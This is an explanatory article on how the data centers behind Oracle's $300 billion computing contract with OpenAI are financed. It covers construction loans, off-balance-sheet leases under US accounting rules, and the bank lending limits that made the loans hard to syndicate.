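# Oracle's data-center debt for its $300 billion OpenAI contract, and the limits of bank lending

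## What did Oracle agree to build for OpenAI, and what was reported in April 2026?

Oracle, an American database and software company, has agreed to supply OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, with about $300 billion of computing power over roughly five years. To deliver it, Oracle needs several very large data centers, and it rents the buildings from developers who borrow money to construct them. On April 23, 2026, Peter Rudegeair and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal reported that the banks that made these loans were struggling to find other lenders to share them.

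Their article, which also ran in the Hindustan Times as *Oracle's Deluge of AI Debt Pushes Wall Street to the Limit*, centers on construction loans, which last a few years and are drawn in stages as the developer builds. JPMorgan Chase and other banks had made such loans for Oracle's sites in Texas and Wisconsin, then spent months trying to syndicate them, or sell parts of them to others. The usual buyers cap how much they will have at stake with any one counterparty, the other party to a contract, whose ability to pay they depend on. These loans were so big that many buyers reached their cap for Oracle. The banks had to keep what they could not sell on their own books, which left less room for the next Oracle project.

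Rudegeair and Jin linked two more events to the same limits on bank lending. Lenders balked at financing an expansion of the data-center complex in Abilene, Texas, if Oracle were the tenant, so the developer, Crusoe, leased it to Microsoft. Some large banks that had funded earlier Oracle sites also did not help finance a campus in Michigan. Its developer, Related Digital, chose Bank of America to lead the financing, partly because that bank had less exposure to Oracle, and decided to issue bonds after seeing the loan market struggle to absorb the earlier deals.

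Nearly all of this comes from "people familiar with the matter". In a loan sale, they are likely to be bankers, borrowers or would-be buyers, any of whom may care how the sale looks. The figures for what Oracle still had to raise are more reliable because they come from credit analysts at a named bank, Morgan Stanley, who estimated $100 billion or more for 2027 and the first half of 2028. Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to American regulators, also gives the account a little support. Published two months after the article, it lists "lender concentration limits" among the things that could raise Oracle's borrowing costs or shut it out of debt markets. This warning is rather specific, though such warnings cover what could happen and are not evidence that it has.

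An Oracle spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its progress in financing and developing the sites, and that its partners had diversified their sources of capital, which kept construction on time. The week before, Oracle had written on X that every data center it was developing for OpenAI was on schedule. Vantage Data Centers, the developer in Texas and Wisconsin, also replied, saying that the banks had largely syndicated its loans in the last quarter of 2025, with more than 50 lenders taking part. It said all the underwriting banks (those that first committed to provide the money) had sold as much of the debt as they needed to.

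Neither Oracle nor Vantage denied in its reply that lenders had hit their caps. Oracle answered a question about money mostly by describing construction, and partners who have "diversified" their funding may well have done so because the first source ran short. Vantage responded more directly by disputing the timing. If the loans had largely found buyers by December 2025, the worst was over months before the article appeared. Rudegeair and Jin's sources put the trouble in late 2025 and early 2026, so the two accounts overlap in the last quarter of 2025 but differ on early 2026. The reporters did acknowledge that lenders had grown more comfortable once Oracle promised to raise all the money it needed for 2026 by issuing roughly $50 billion of stock and bonds.

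### Oracle before the contract

Larry Ellison founded Oracle in 1977, and for most of its history the company has sold databases, business software and support contracts for them. Support provides steady revenue because customers pay in advance, usually for a year, and nearly all of them renew.

Oracle (2025) reported revenue of $15.9 billion for the quarter that ended on May 31, 2025, the last before the OpenAI contract reached its accounts. Only $3.0 billion of that came from cloud infrastructure, which means servers, storage and networking that customers rent to run their own software. Spread evenly over five years, the $300 billion contract would bring in $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's total revenue of $57.4 billion for the fiscal year that ended the same day.

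Cloud services grew from 37% of Oracle's revenue in the year to May 2024 to 51% two years later. Over the same period, ready-made applications fell from 65% of cloud revenue to 47%, while the share from rented infrastructure, which AI companies buy, rose. Renting out infrastructure takes far more capital than selling software, because a company has to buy servers before it can rent them out, whereas it can sell another copy of a program at almost no extra cost.

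### The contract

On June 30, 2025, Oracle told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had signed several large cloud agreements, including one with an unnamed customer that would bring in more than $30 billion a year from its fiscal year 2028, as RCR Wireless reported in *Oracle signs $30 billion-a-year cloud contract, amid explosive growth*. By July 3, the trade press had named OpenAI as the customer. CIOTech Outlook reported in *OpenAI Secures 4.5GW from Oracle for Stargate AI Data Centers* (2025) that OpenAI would rent about 4.5 gigawatts of capacity and that Oracle's $30 billion deal was partly tied to it. OpenAI confirmed the capacity on July 22 in *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) but did not give a price.

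On September 9, 2025, Oracle reported a backlog of $455 billion, up from $138 billion three months earlier. Backlog is contracted revenue for services not yet delivered. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing people familiar with the agreement, that most of the new business was a five-year, $300 billion contract with OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, according to WSJ*. OpenAI confirmed the deal on September 10, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025). On September 23, OpenAI (2025) itself described the July agreement as a partnership exceeding $300 billion over the next five years.

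The contract was not in Oracle's backlog on May 31, 2025 but was there by August 31, so it dates from that summer. Oracle has been vague about the customer throughout its filings. *Oracle, Adding It Up*, on the blog capefearadvisors, notes that the 2026 annual report still attributes a $500 billion rise in backlog to "certain significant cloud contracts" without naming a customer.

Oracle must provide finished data centers, fitted with servers, specialized chips, electricity and cooling, on an agreed schedule. OpenAI must pay $300 billion over the life of the contract for the computing, which it uses to train its models and run them for customers. That sum is not the cost of construction, and Infobae's *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir su contrato* (2026) notes that Oracle does not have to come up with it all at once.

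Ticong (2025) reports in *OpenAI Commits $300B to Oracle in Risky Cloud Pact* that payments under the contract start in 2027 and grow as more sites open. That timing matches Oracle's June 2025 filing, which gave a figure of "more than" $30 billion a year starting in fiscal year 2028, which begins in June 2027. But five years at $30 billion would total $150 billion, half of what OpenAI later confirmed. Payments could rise steeply from a low first year to close the gap, since Oracle gave no upper limit and said only when the $30 billion level would begin. The companies may also have enlarged the deal over the summer. Neither has published anything that settles which explanation is right. The often-quoted $60 billion a year is best taken as an average, and payments in the early years will probably be well below it.

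For the debt, the timing of payments matters more than the exact yearly sums. Someone must pay for land, buildings, power equipment and chips before OpenAI owes anything for using them. Oracle warns that such commitments may require large cash outlays before the matching revenue arrives, or in excess of it. Customers cover some of this early, and prepayments with a significant financing element brought Oracle $4.6 billion in the year to May 2026. Lenders have to finance much of the rest, and they ultimately rely on OpenAI, which was taking in roughly $10 billion a year when it signed the contract.

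### Stargate and the five campuses

Developers measure AI data centers by the electric power they can draw, because power limits how many chips a site can run. The Oracle agreement is for 4.5 gigawatts, about as much as 4 million American households use, according to The Decoder.

This capacity is part of a larger program called Stargate. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, announced it at the White House in January 2025 as a commitment to invest $500 billion in 10 gigawatts of American data centers over four years. By July 2025 OpenAI was using the name for its computing projects in general, including those with the cloud company CoreWeave and some services that Microsoft was to provide. Stargate therefore includes projects outside the Oracle contract. Of the five new sites that OpenAI announced in September 2025, two (Lordstown in Ohio and Milam County in Texas)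 are joint projects with SoftBank and are not part of Oracle's borrowing.

Five campuses do matter for Oracle:

| Campus | Developer | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | 1.2 gigawatts |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage Data Centers | "gigawatt scale"; also in the joint total below |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage Data Centers | in the joint total below |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Stack Infrastructure | in the joint total below |
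| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | added after the joint total |

OpenAI said in September 2025 that the sites in Shackelford County, Doña Ana County and Wisconsin, together with a possible 600-megawatt expansion near Abilene, could deliver over 5.5 gigawatts. Without the expansion, the three new campuses account for at least 4.9 gigawatts, a little more than the contract calls for. Two weeks before that announcement, Ticong wrote that Oracle was planning sites in Wyoming and Pennsylvania, but neither state is on the final list of five.

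Abilene is the original Stargate site. *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute* gives its capacity as 1.2 gigawatts, which is in addition to the 4.5 gigawatts. Rudegeair and Jin still count its loans with the others, which is reasonable because the tenant and the final user are the same. Abilene is also the most advanced site. Oracle delivered the first racks of Nvidia chips there in June 2025, and OpenAI began early training runs within weeks. According to Infobae, Oracle said in November 2026 that construction was close to complete and that OpenAI had trained its Astra-6 model there. Shackelford County, the next in line, had all its permits by then and was awaiting its first servers.

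### Loans, bonds and ratings

A loan is a private agreement between a borrower and one or more banks. A bond is a debt divided into many identical pieces, which investors such as insurers and pension funds buy and can resell on a market. Because loans and bonds draw on different pools of money, bond investors may still have plenty of capacity to lend against Oracle after banks have lent all they are willing to. That is why Related Digital could switch from bank loans to bonds.

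A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. Its price is quoted in basis points, each one hundredth of a percentage point. On December 4, 2026, a five-year swap on Oracle's debt cost about 385 basis points, according to Infobae's *El tropiezo de ingresos de OpenAI dispara a niveles récord el riesgo* (2026). At that price, insuring $10 million of Oracle's bonds costs about $385,000 a year.

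Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. At S&P, one of the largest agencies, the top grade is AAA. Grades down to BBB- are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade, or junk. Many funds and insurers are allowed to hold little or no junk debt, so a company downgraded to junk loses buyers for its debt. S&P rated Oracle BBB, two steps above junk, when the April article appeared. It cut the rating to BBB- in July 2026 and had not changed it by early December.

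Oracle's fiscal year ends on May 31, so fiscal 2027 runs from June 2026 to May 2027. Its forecasts for a given year therefore cover a period that starts seven months earlier than the one covered by analysts who use calendar years.

### Why Oracle has to borrow

Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. It can be deeply negative at a profitable company, because accountants spread the cost of a server over the years it is used, while the supplier has to be paid up front. In fiscal 2026 Oracle earned a net profit of $17.1 billion, but its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion. Its spending on buildings and equipment rose to $55.7 billion, from $21.2 billion the year before, and its operations produced $32.0 billion of cash, enough to cover 57% of that spending.

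That ratio alone does not set Oracle apart. Morgan Stanley analysts cited by Rudegeair and Jin expect the big technology companies to cover only about half of their $3 trillion of AI spending through 2028 from their own cash. Google, Microsoft and Meta also borrow, but they start from a far stronger position. The 57-cent figure also makes Oracle look better than it is, because the developers' construction loans pay for much of the building work and aren't counted in Oracle's capital spending.

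Oracle's smaller size explains part of the gap. The venture investor Tunguz compared Oracle's revenue, about $64 billion a year in late 2025, with more than $200 billion each at Microsoft and Amazon, and concluded that Oracle was taking on debts fit for a company three or four times as large. He put Oracle's debt at five times its shareholders' equity (the owners' stake in the company), compared with 23% of equity at Microsoft, 15% at Meta and 7% at Google. His figures for the rivals come from 2024 filings, so the ratios are approximate. Ticong estimated a gap about half as large, with Oracle's ratio more than ten times Microsoft's. By May 31, 2026, Oracle's debt had grown to $129.5 billion.

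If a customer abandons a data center, rivals such as Google and Microsoft could also use the spare machines for their own enormous services. Oracle has much less use for them, a weakness that S&P stressed when it cut the company's rating, as reported in The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. Unlike Microsoft's lenders, who can rely on Microsoft itself, lenders to an Oracle site therefore have to consider OpenAI as well.

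Some analysts view Oracle's position more favorably. Gil Luria of the brokerage D.A. Davidson ranked it just behind Amazon, Microsoft and Google and well ahead of the smaller cloud companies because its software business generates cash, according to Benzinga's *Why Oracle's AI Spending Spree Has Wall Street On Edge*. He thought the main risk was execution. His ranking seems right, but the $32.0 billion Oracle generated from operations in fiscal 2026 already includes the software cash, and Oracle still had a shortfall.

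In November 2026, Oracle repeated its forecast that free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 (December 2027 to May 2028) and exceed $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Until then, outside money will fund part of the build-out. Much of it is money that developers can borrow because Oracle has promised to pay rent.

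## Why does the construction debt not appear on Oracle's balance sheet?

The construction debt is not on Oracle's balance sheet because Oracle is not the borrower. For each campus, the developer sets up a separate project company that owns the data center and borrows to build it. Oracle promises only to rent the finished building. Under American accounting rules, Oracle records that promise as a liability when the building is ready for use, which can be years after signing the lease.

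### The project company and its loan

A project company (or special-purpose vehicle) keeps one site's debts separate from everything else the developer owns. If the Wisconsin campus failed, its lenders could normally seize the campus but not Vantage's other data centers. The separation also protects the lenders, because financial trouble elsewhere in Vantage's business should not affect the campus they financed.

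The developer and outside investors put in equity, which bears the first losses because lenders are repaid first. Equity usually covers a small part of the cost, and banks won't lend the rest without evidence that somebody will pay for the finished building. Oracle's lease provides that evidence. *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* (Peck, 2026) reported that Oracle's commitment to lease the New Mexico campus helped its developers borrow some $18 billion from about 20 banks.

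The project company collects no rent during construction, so it usually borrows the interest on its construction loan too, which adds to its debt. Once the building is finished, Oracle installs its servers and starts paying rent. The project company then replaces the construction loan with longer-term debt, often bonds, whose buyers may accept a lower interest rate because there is no longer a risk that the building won't be finished.

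The banks depend on that replacement. According to Octus' *Banks Prep Series of Multibillion-Dollar Debt Offerings for Oracle*, a November 2025 article, Vantage's loans were to run for four years, with two possible one-year extensions. Rent that arrives over 15 years or more cannot pay off a loan in four to six years. If bond investors no longer want exposure to Oracle by about 2030, the banks may have to extend the loans further or take losses.

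| Campus | Developer | Debt | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas (original site) | Crusoe | about $10 billion | construction loans |
| Shackelford County, Texas, and Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage Data Centers | $38 billion | two construction loans, of $23 billion and $15 billion |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Stack Infrastructure | about $18 billion | loans from about 20 banks |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | about $14 billion | bonds |

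The totals for Abilene, Vantage and New Mexico come from Rudegeair and Jin's article in the Hindustan Times, and an earlier Financial Times tally supports them. *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the tally included $28 billion of loans to Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, which equals the Abilene and New Mexico totals combined, and $38 billion then still under discussion for Vantage. All four rows add up to about $80 billion. If Oracle had to count this debt, its own borrowings of $129.5 billion would rise by about three-fifths.

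### Who pays for the chips, and what OpenAI rents

The loans pay for land, buildings, and power and cooling equipment. Oracle buys most of the servers and chips, which account for much of its capital spending, so the chips are not normally part of the lenders' collateral. A lender that took over a campus would get a building with a power connection and would need to find another tenant.

Some of Oracle's customers now pay for chips themselves. In its results for the quarter that ended in February 2026, Oracle said that in most of its newly signed large AI contracts, customers either paid for the chips in advance or bought them and supplied them to Oracle. By June, Oracle put the value of prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts at $75 billion. OpenAI signed its contract in the summer of 2025, before Oracle described these terms, so they may not apply to it.

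Rudegeair and Jin call OpenAI the subtenant at these sites, meaning a company that rents space from the main tenant and has a right to occupy part of the building. Oracle, however, books its cloud customers' payments as revenue from a service, either evenly over the contract or according to how much computing they use. Its fiscal 2026 lease note lists only costs where a company would normally report income from subletting. Under this accounting, OpenAI buys the output of machines that Oracle runs and has no claim to the building.

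Calling OpenAI a "subtenant" reflects the source of the money, since Oracle expects to pay its rent out of what OpenAI pays for computing. The legal difference between a subtenant and a cloud customer would matter most if Oracle failed. A subtenant already in the building could sign a new lease directly with the project company, while a cloud customer would also need someone to own and operate the servers. In either case, Oracle owes the rent even if OpenAI stops paying.

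### How rent repays the loan

The rents at these campuses are private, so the following example uses invented but plausible numbers. Suppose a campus costs $12.5 billion, of which investors provide $2.5 billion and lenders $10 billion. When the building is finished, the project company replaces its construction loan with $10 billion of long-term debt at 6.5% interest, which it repays in equal yearly installments over a 17-year lease. For a debt D, an interest rate r and n years, the installment is:

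D × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

That gives $989 million a year. In the first year, $650 million of it is interest and $339 million repays the debt. As the debt falls, the interest shrinks each year and more of the installment goes to repayment.

Lenders want the rent to exceed the loan installment in case something goes wrong. If they require rent of 1.25 times the installment, Oracle pays about $1.24 billion a year. The $247 million left after the installment goes to the investors, a return of just under 10% on their $2.5 billion. The example assumes that Oracle pays the running costs on top of the rent, which is common in such leases and fits Oracle's accounts, which list $13.3 billion of separate commitments, mainly for data-center power.

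Changes in interest rates affect the investors first. If the long-term debt cost 8% instead of 6.5%, the installment would rise to $1.10 billion and the investors' share would fall by more than 40%, to $140 million. The lenders would still be paid in full. The rent would cover the installment until the rate reached nearly 10%.

A bigger worry for the lenders is the length of OpenAI's contract. When the five-year contract ended, the project company in the example would still owe $8.1 billion of the original $10 billion. The lenders would then rely on OpenAI to renew, on Oracle to find another customer, or on Oracle to pay rent for a building it could not fill. Oracle warns its shareholders that its leases typically don't match the length or pricing of its customer contracts, and that it may be unable to find someone to take over the space on acceptable terms.

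### What lenders could claim from Oracle

Lenders to a project company usually take a mortgage on the land and building, a pledge of its shares, and an assignment of the lease. The assignment lets them collect Oracle's rent directly if the project company defaults.

The lenders' claim on Oracle is normally limited to the lease. If Oracle stopped paying while it was solvent, they could sue for the rent as it came due, usually minus any rent from a new tenant, but they could not demand that Oracle repay the loan. They also carry much of the risk of delay, because a tenant does not normally owe rent on an unfinished building. Oracle used this protection in September 2026, when it sent the New Mexico developer a force majeure notice that reserved its right to delay payments without canceling the lease.

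If Oracle went bankrupt, the project company's lenders would have a much weaker claim than Oracle's own bondholders. The US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company reject a lease, and it caps the landlord's claim for future rent at one year's rent or the rent for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of three years. If all 17 years of the example lease remained, the cap would be about two and a half years' rent, or $3.2 billion. A holder of $10 billion of Oracle's own bonds could claim the full amount. The project company's lenders would keep the building, but Oracle would probably go bankrupt only if AI data centers had lost much of their value.

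In at least one case, Oracle has had to offer more than a promise of rent. Its annual report for fiscal 2026 mentions a lease for which it guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of the landlord's borrowing, due in September 2026. A guarantee gives lenders a direct claim on Oracle for the debt. Oracle did not name the landlord, and the sum is small compared with the $80 billion of project debt.

### When the lease becomes a liability

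The American lease accounting standard, ASC 842, requires companies to record a lease on the date it commences, which is when the landlord makes the building available. The tenant discounts all the payments it owes over the lease, because a dollar due in 15 years is worth less than a dollar today, and records the total as a lease liability. It also records an asset of similar size for the right to use the building.

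Oracle generally discounts future rent at its own cost of borrowing, which averaged 5.7% across its leases in May 2026. At that rate, the 17 years of rent in the example, which total $21 billion, become a liability of $13.2 billion, so the cost of the building does eventually reach Oracle's balance sheet. The liability is larger than the $10 billion that the project company borrowed because Oracle's rent also has to provide a return for the investors.

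Oracle doesn't count its lease liabilities as borrowings. It reported them separately in May 2026, when they totaled $37.9 billion. About $30.2 billion came from operating leases, which work like ordinary rent. The other $7.7 billion came from finance leases, which come close to a purchase, for example because they cover most of the building's useful life.

Until its leases begin, Oracle reports them only in the notes to its accounts, as a single undiscounted total of future payments. *AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026), a Reuters analysis in The Spokesman-Review, points out that such a total can't simply be added to a company's debt because it is undiscounted.

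### When Oracle would have to count the loan itself

Under two sets of accounting rules, Oracle could keep a project company's debt off its balance sheet only as long as it controlled neither the company nor the building.

Under the consolidation rules (ASC 810), when a company has too little equity to finance itself without other support, a party that meets two conditions must add the company and all its debts to its own accounts, even if it doesn't legally own the company. The party must have the power to direct the activities that most affect the company's results, and it must stand to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant. An ordinary tenant lacks that power because the developer decides how to build, finance, re-let and sell the property. A tenant moves closer to having to consolidate its landlord if it guarantees the debt, promises the landlord a minimum resale value,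 or holds an option to buy the building cheaply. Oracle's $3.3 billion guarantee exposes it to losses at one landlord, but Oracle would have to consolidate that landlord only if it also had the power to direct the landlord's most important activities.

The lease standard has a separate test for buildings under construction. A tenant that controls the building during construction must account for it as an owner would and record the construction financing as its own debt. One sign of control is the right to buy the unfinished building at any time. Another is that the landlord has no other use for the building and the tenant must pay for the work done so far. A data center designed around one customer's machines could come close to meeting this test, so the wording of each lease is important.

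Judgments like these can be difficult. capefearadvisors notes that Deloitte, the auditor of the cloud company CoreWeave, singled out two questions as especially hard: whether customer contracts were services or leases, and whether CoreWeave had to consolidate a financing vehicle. Oracle's auditor, Ernst & Young, gave the company's fiscal 2026 accounts a clean opinion and singled out only a tax question. This is somewhat reassuring, but auditors have latitude over what they single out, and a clean opinion that Oracle followed the accounting rules does not show that it can afford the rent.

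### From $100 billion to $288 billion in a year

At the end of August 2025, Oracle had $100 billion in leases that had not yet started, according to CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits*. Three months later the total was $248 billion, a 148% increase according to TechRadar. Oracle signed its contract with OpenAI that summer, so the timing suggests that many of the new leases are for OpenAI's campuses. Oracle has confirmed only that substantially all of the leases relate to data centers and cloud capacity, and it does not break down the total by customer.

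The total then leveled off at $261 billion at the end of February 2026, according to Primary Ignition's *Oracle Cloud Revenue Growth Hits 30% as $664B Backlog Mounts* (2026), and Oracle reported $260 billion for the end of May. By August 31 it had risen to $288 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026).

This total could stay level while Oracle kept signing leases, because a lease drops out of it when the building opens and the liability moves to the balance sheet. More buildings were opening, and the long-term part of Oracle's operating lease liabilities rose from $11.5 billion in May 2025 to $16.3 billion in November, as Oracle reported at the time, and then to $26.6 billion by May 2026. In the summer quarter of 2026, the total grew by $28 billion even as Oracle brought another 850 megawatts of capacity into service,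 so it probably signed new leases worth more than $28 billion.

Spread evenly over 17 years, the middle of the 15-to-19-year range, the $260 billion comes to roughly $15.3 billion a year, compared with the $3.0 billion Oracle paid on its leases in fiscal 2026. Discounted at 5.7%, these payments would add about $164 billion of liabilities to Oracle's balance sheet if every lease began at once. The true figure is likely to be somewhat lower, because rents tend to rise over time and later payments are discounted more heavily. Even so, Oracle's obligation for the unopened buildings is larger than everything it has borrowed.

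### Debt in all but name?

In *Oracle's $248 Billion Rent is Next AI 'Bombshell'*, Bryant (2025) called the lease total the most striking number in Oracle's December 2025 results. Oracle disclosed it in the full quarterly filing, a day after the press release and analyst call. In *AI Patient Zero*, Dubitsky (2026) adds about $300 billion of binding leases and equipment purchases to Oracle's debt. He calculates that Oracle's real debt is 9.3 times its yearly earnings, which he considers far too high for an investment-grade company.

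Much about the leases supports these critics. The banks lent because Oracle had promised to pay, and people in the market spoke of the loans as Oracle's. Octus, for example, described them as debt offerings "for Oracle", although the project companies were the borrowers. The leases also run about three times as long as OpenAI's contract. Oracle is in much the same position as a company that borrowed $10 billion to put up its own building, except that Oracle won't own the building at the end.

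The accounting treatment still has a sound basis, because Oracle has received nothing until the developer delivers a building, and should owe little or no rent if the developer never does. Companies treat equipment orders the same way. After May 2026 Oracle committed to buy another $19 billion of cloud equipment, and that also appeared only in the notes. Oracle is not unusual in keeping these leases off its balance sheet. The Spokesman-Review counted $1.09 trillion of uncommenced leases at five big technology companies, with Microsoft ($329 billion) and Meta ($279 billion) both ahead of Oracle, and noted that the companies disclose these commitments openly. Oracle does stand out in proportion, since its uncommenced leases were nearly seven times the lease liabilities already on its balance sheet, compared with a little under four times at Microsoft.

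The leverage figures differ mainly because analysts disagree about which leases to count and which earnings to compare them with. Reuters put Oracle's borrowings in May 2026 at 4.4 times its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization over the previous year, or 5.7 times with the leases that had already begun. Adding the $164 billion estimated above for leases that had not begun would raise the ratio to about 11. That would overstate Oracle's leverage, because it would compare the rent on unopened buildings with a year in which those buildings earned nothing. S&P includes those leases in its forecast and still expects a ratio of around 4.4 in fiscal 2027, when Oracle should be earning more.

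The critics' view is a better guide than the balance sheet to whether Oracle can pay its bills in 2029. If construction goes as Oracle hopes, the leases will become fixed yearly payments, which Oracle can escape only if a developer fails to deliver or Oracle negotiates a way out. The leases still differ from bonds because the payments depend on delivery and claims for them are limited in bankruptcy. The $260 billion figure overstates the obligation because it is not discounted to present value. About $160 billion is a fairer measure of what was still to come in May 2026.

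Banks have always had to account for the leases, so a bank that lends to the Wisconsin project company counts the loan against its lending limit for Oracle, whether or not Oracle reports any debt.

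## Why do banks limit their lending against a single tenant?

If Oracle stopped paying rent, the project companies in Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico would all lose their only income, and a bank that had lent to each of them would see several loans go bad together. Banks cap their total lending against any one company to limit that kind of loss, but the caps also make it harder for banks to sell parts of a loan to one another.

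### How banks sell a large loan

A developer that needs $20 billion can't easily negotiate with 40 lenders at once, so it signs with a few underwriting banks for the whole sum so that construction can start. These banks earn fees for committing the money and plan from the beginning to keep only part of the loan. They sell the rest in stages, usually to a few other large banks first and then to a wider group of lenders.

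Suppose, with invented figures, that four banks underwrite $20 billion. Each commits $5 billion and earns a 2% fee, or $100 million. Each plans to keep $1 billion and sell $4 billion. If buyers pay 99 cents on the dollar, the discount costs each bank $40 million, leaving $60 million of the fee. At 97 cents, the discount costs $120 million, which is more than the fee. Each bank must then either sell at a loss or keep debt it had planned to sell.

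In *Pipeline Risk in Leveraged Loan Syndication*, Bruche, Malherbe and Meisenzahl (2017) found that when investors would pay less than expected for loans to heavily indebted companies, banks had to keep larger shares of those loans. These banks then arranged fewer loans and lent less. In the published version, Bruche and colleagues (2020) attribute part of this problem to investors who pretend to have little interest in a loan to get better terms. To discourage this, banks sell popular loans a little too cheaply, and when interest is weak they offer investors less of the loan and keep more themselves.

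A bank that underwrites data-center construction loans faces much the same risk, though the market is different. Concentration limits add to the risk because a bank that has reached its cap for Oracle can't buy the loan at any price, whereas an investor who is bluffing will buy at a lower one. The underwriting bank then has to find new buyers, and there are few outside the banking industry. Many funds would rather invest all their cash on the first day than keep it ready for a developer to draw over several years.

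### What an unsold share does to a bank

Regulators require banks to fund part of every loan with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, so that shareholders bear losses before depositors do. JPMorgan Chase's *Pillar 3 Regulatory Capital Disclosures* (2026) put the bank's requirement for common equity, the strictest measure of capital, at 11.5% of its assets, weighted for risk. An ordinary corporate loan usually has a weight of 100%, so each $1 billion loan requires about $115 million of common equity. If JPMorgan commits to lend for more than a year, the amount it hasn't yet paid out generally counts at half.

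If a bank with JPMorgan's capital requirement failed to sell any of the $4 billion in the example, it would eventually tie up $460 million more capital than it had planned. At the end of June 2026, JPMorgan had $346.2 billion of total capital, about $28 billion more than the rules required, so a shortage of capital would not have kept it from lending to another Oracle campus.

The unsold share does more damage by using up room under the bank's cap for Oracle. Under both of the main American legal limits, a binding commitment counts in full, so a $1 billion construction loan takes up $1 billion of the limit before the developer has drawn anything. The bank gets that room back only when it sells the loan or the borrower repays it. Vantage's loans run for four to six years, so a bank that reached its Oracle limit with them in 2025 could remain at that limit until about 2030.

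Selling part of a loan frees up room under a bank's legal lending limit only if the buyer takes a proportionate share of the risk and has no right to recover its losses from the seller. A bank can exclude other lenders' shares from the start if they sign binding commitments at the same time as it does. If it signs first and looks for buyers later, as an underwriting bank does, it has to count the whole amount until they buy. Many banks set a higher temporary internal limit for loans they are about to sell, but this doesn't help if the sale takes months.

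### How much the law allows

The older of the two legal limits applies to national banks, which are federally chartered and include JPMorgan's main banking subsidiary. eCFR's *Lending Limits* (1995), the online text of the federal rule, caps a national bank's loans to one borrower at 15% of its "capital and surplus", meaning its regulatory capital plus some of its reserves for loan losses. The bank may lend another 10% if easily sold securities or bullion fully secure the extra amount. A mortgage on a data center doesn't qualify, so the limit for an Oracle campus is 15%.

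The Federal Reserve added another limit in 2018, as Congress required. It explained in Federal Register's *Single Counterparty Credit Limits for Bank Holding Companies and Foreign Banking Organizations* (2018) that the older limits often left out derivatives and did not cover a bank's whole group. Under eCFR's *Single-Counterparty Credit Limits* (2018), the largest American banking groups may each have exposure to any one counterparty of no more than 25% of their tier 1 capital, which is mostly common equity with some preferred stock. The cap is 15% between the very largest banks. The eCFR also sets a 25% limit for the American operations of large foreign banks, measured against the parent's capital, which matters for lenders such as Japan's MUFG.

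JPMorgan's published capital gives an idea of how generous these limits are:

| Limit | How large it is | For JPMorgan, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal lending limit | 15% of the national bank's capital and surplus | at least $46.6 billion |
| Single-counterparty limit | 25% of the group's tier 1 capital | $80.7 billion |
| Internal cap on Oracle | whatever the bank decides | not published |

JPMorgan could have lent the entire $38 billion for the two Vantage campuses, in Texas and Wisconsin, without breaking either legal limit. The loans for Abilene and New Mexico bring the total to $66 billion, and JPMorgan would have had to hold more than 70% of that to break the tighter limit. These calculations use its capital from a few months after the banks started selling the Vantage loans, but its capital would have had to be nearly a fifth lower for the $38 billion to exceed that limit.

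The legal limit is much lower for smaller banks. A national bank with $10 billion of capital and surplus may lend one borrower only $1.5 billion. The limit could therefore have restrained some of the buyers, though a bank of that size would probably have wanted to lend less than that anyway.

### Is Oracle the borrower?

The comparison above assumes that all these loans count as loans to Oracle. That is the least favorable assumption for JPMorgan, and the rules don't clearly require it.

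The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, normally treats the company that signs a loan as the borrower, even if the lender can recover its money only from the collateral. In *Interpretive Letter #955* (2003), the OCC agreed to treat a bank's loans to an equipment-leasing company as loans to the customers who leased the equipment, but only if the bank met six conditions. Among other things, the bank had to check each customer's credit, receive the lease payments directly, and have the right to pursue the customer for any shortfall. The OCC called this exception "extremely narrow", and it covers equipment rather than buildings. Oracle's promise to pay rent is therefore not enough to make Oracle the legal borrower.

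Under the lending-limit rule, a bank must still combine its loans to different project companies if it expects repayment from the same source and none of them has enough other income to repay in full. OCC's *Interpretive Letter #1052* (2006) applied this test to a bank that wanted to lease handheld computers to a bakery's delivery drivers. The drivers were independent contractors, but the bakery was their only source of income. The OCC decided that the bank had to combine the leases because many of the drivers would probably default at the same time if the bakery closed.

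The project companies in Wisconsin and New Mexico similarly have different owners but rely on Oracle for their rent. Even if a bank expects bonds or other long-term debt to repay its construction loan, it still depends on Oracle, because the buyers of that debt will rely on the same rent. A building with a large power connection could plausibly attract another tenant, but that tenant would provide no income until it signed a lease.

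Even if a bank has to combine its loans to the project companies, it may not have to add its loans to Oracle. Oracle has other income to repay its own loans, so the common-source test arguably does not cover those loans. The bank could then have one legal limit for the project companies as a group and another for Oracle, unless the OCC used its case-by-case power to combine the two.

The Federal Reserve's rule is stricter on this point, but only for large exposures. When a banking group's exposure to one counterparty exceeds 5% of its tier 1 capital, the group must check whether that counterparty's finances are closely tied to another's. One test is whether either company gets at least half its revenue from the other. A project company with Oracle as its only tenant would meet that test once the rent began. The group would then have to count the project company's loan as part of its exposure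 to Oracle, unless the Federal Reserve granted relief.

For JPMorgan, 5% is $16.1 billion. The threshold applies to each counterparty separately, so JPMorgan could lend $15 billion to each of several project companies without having to run the check on any of them. The Federal Reserve can order a group to combine exposures if it thinks the group is evading the rule.

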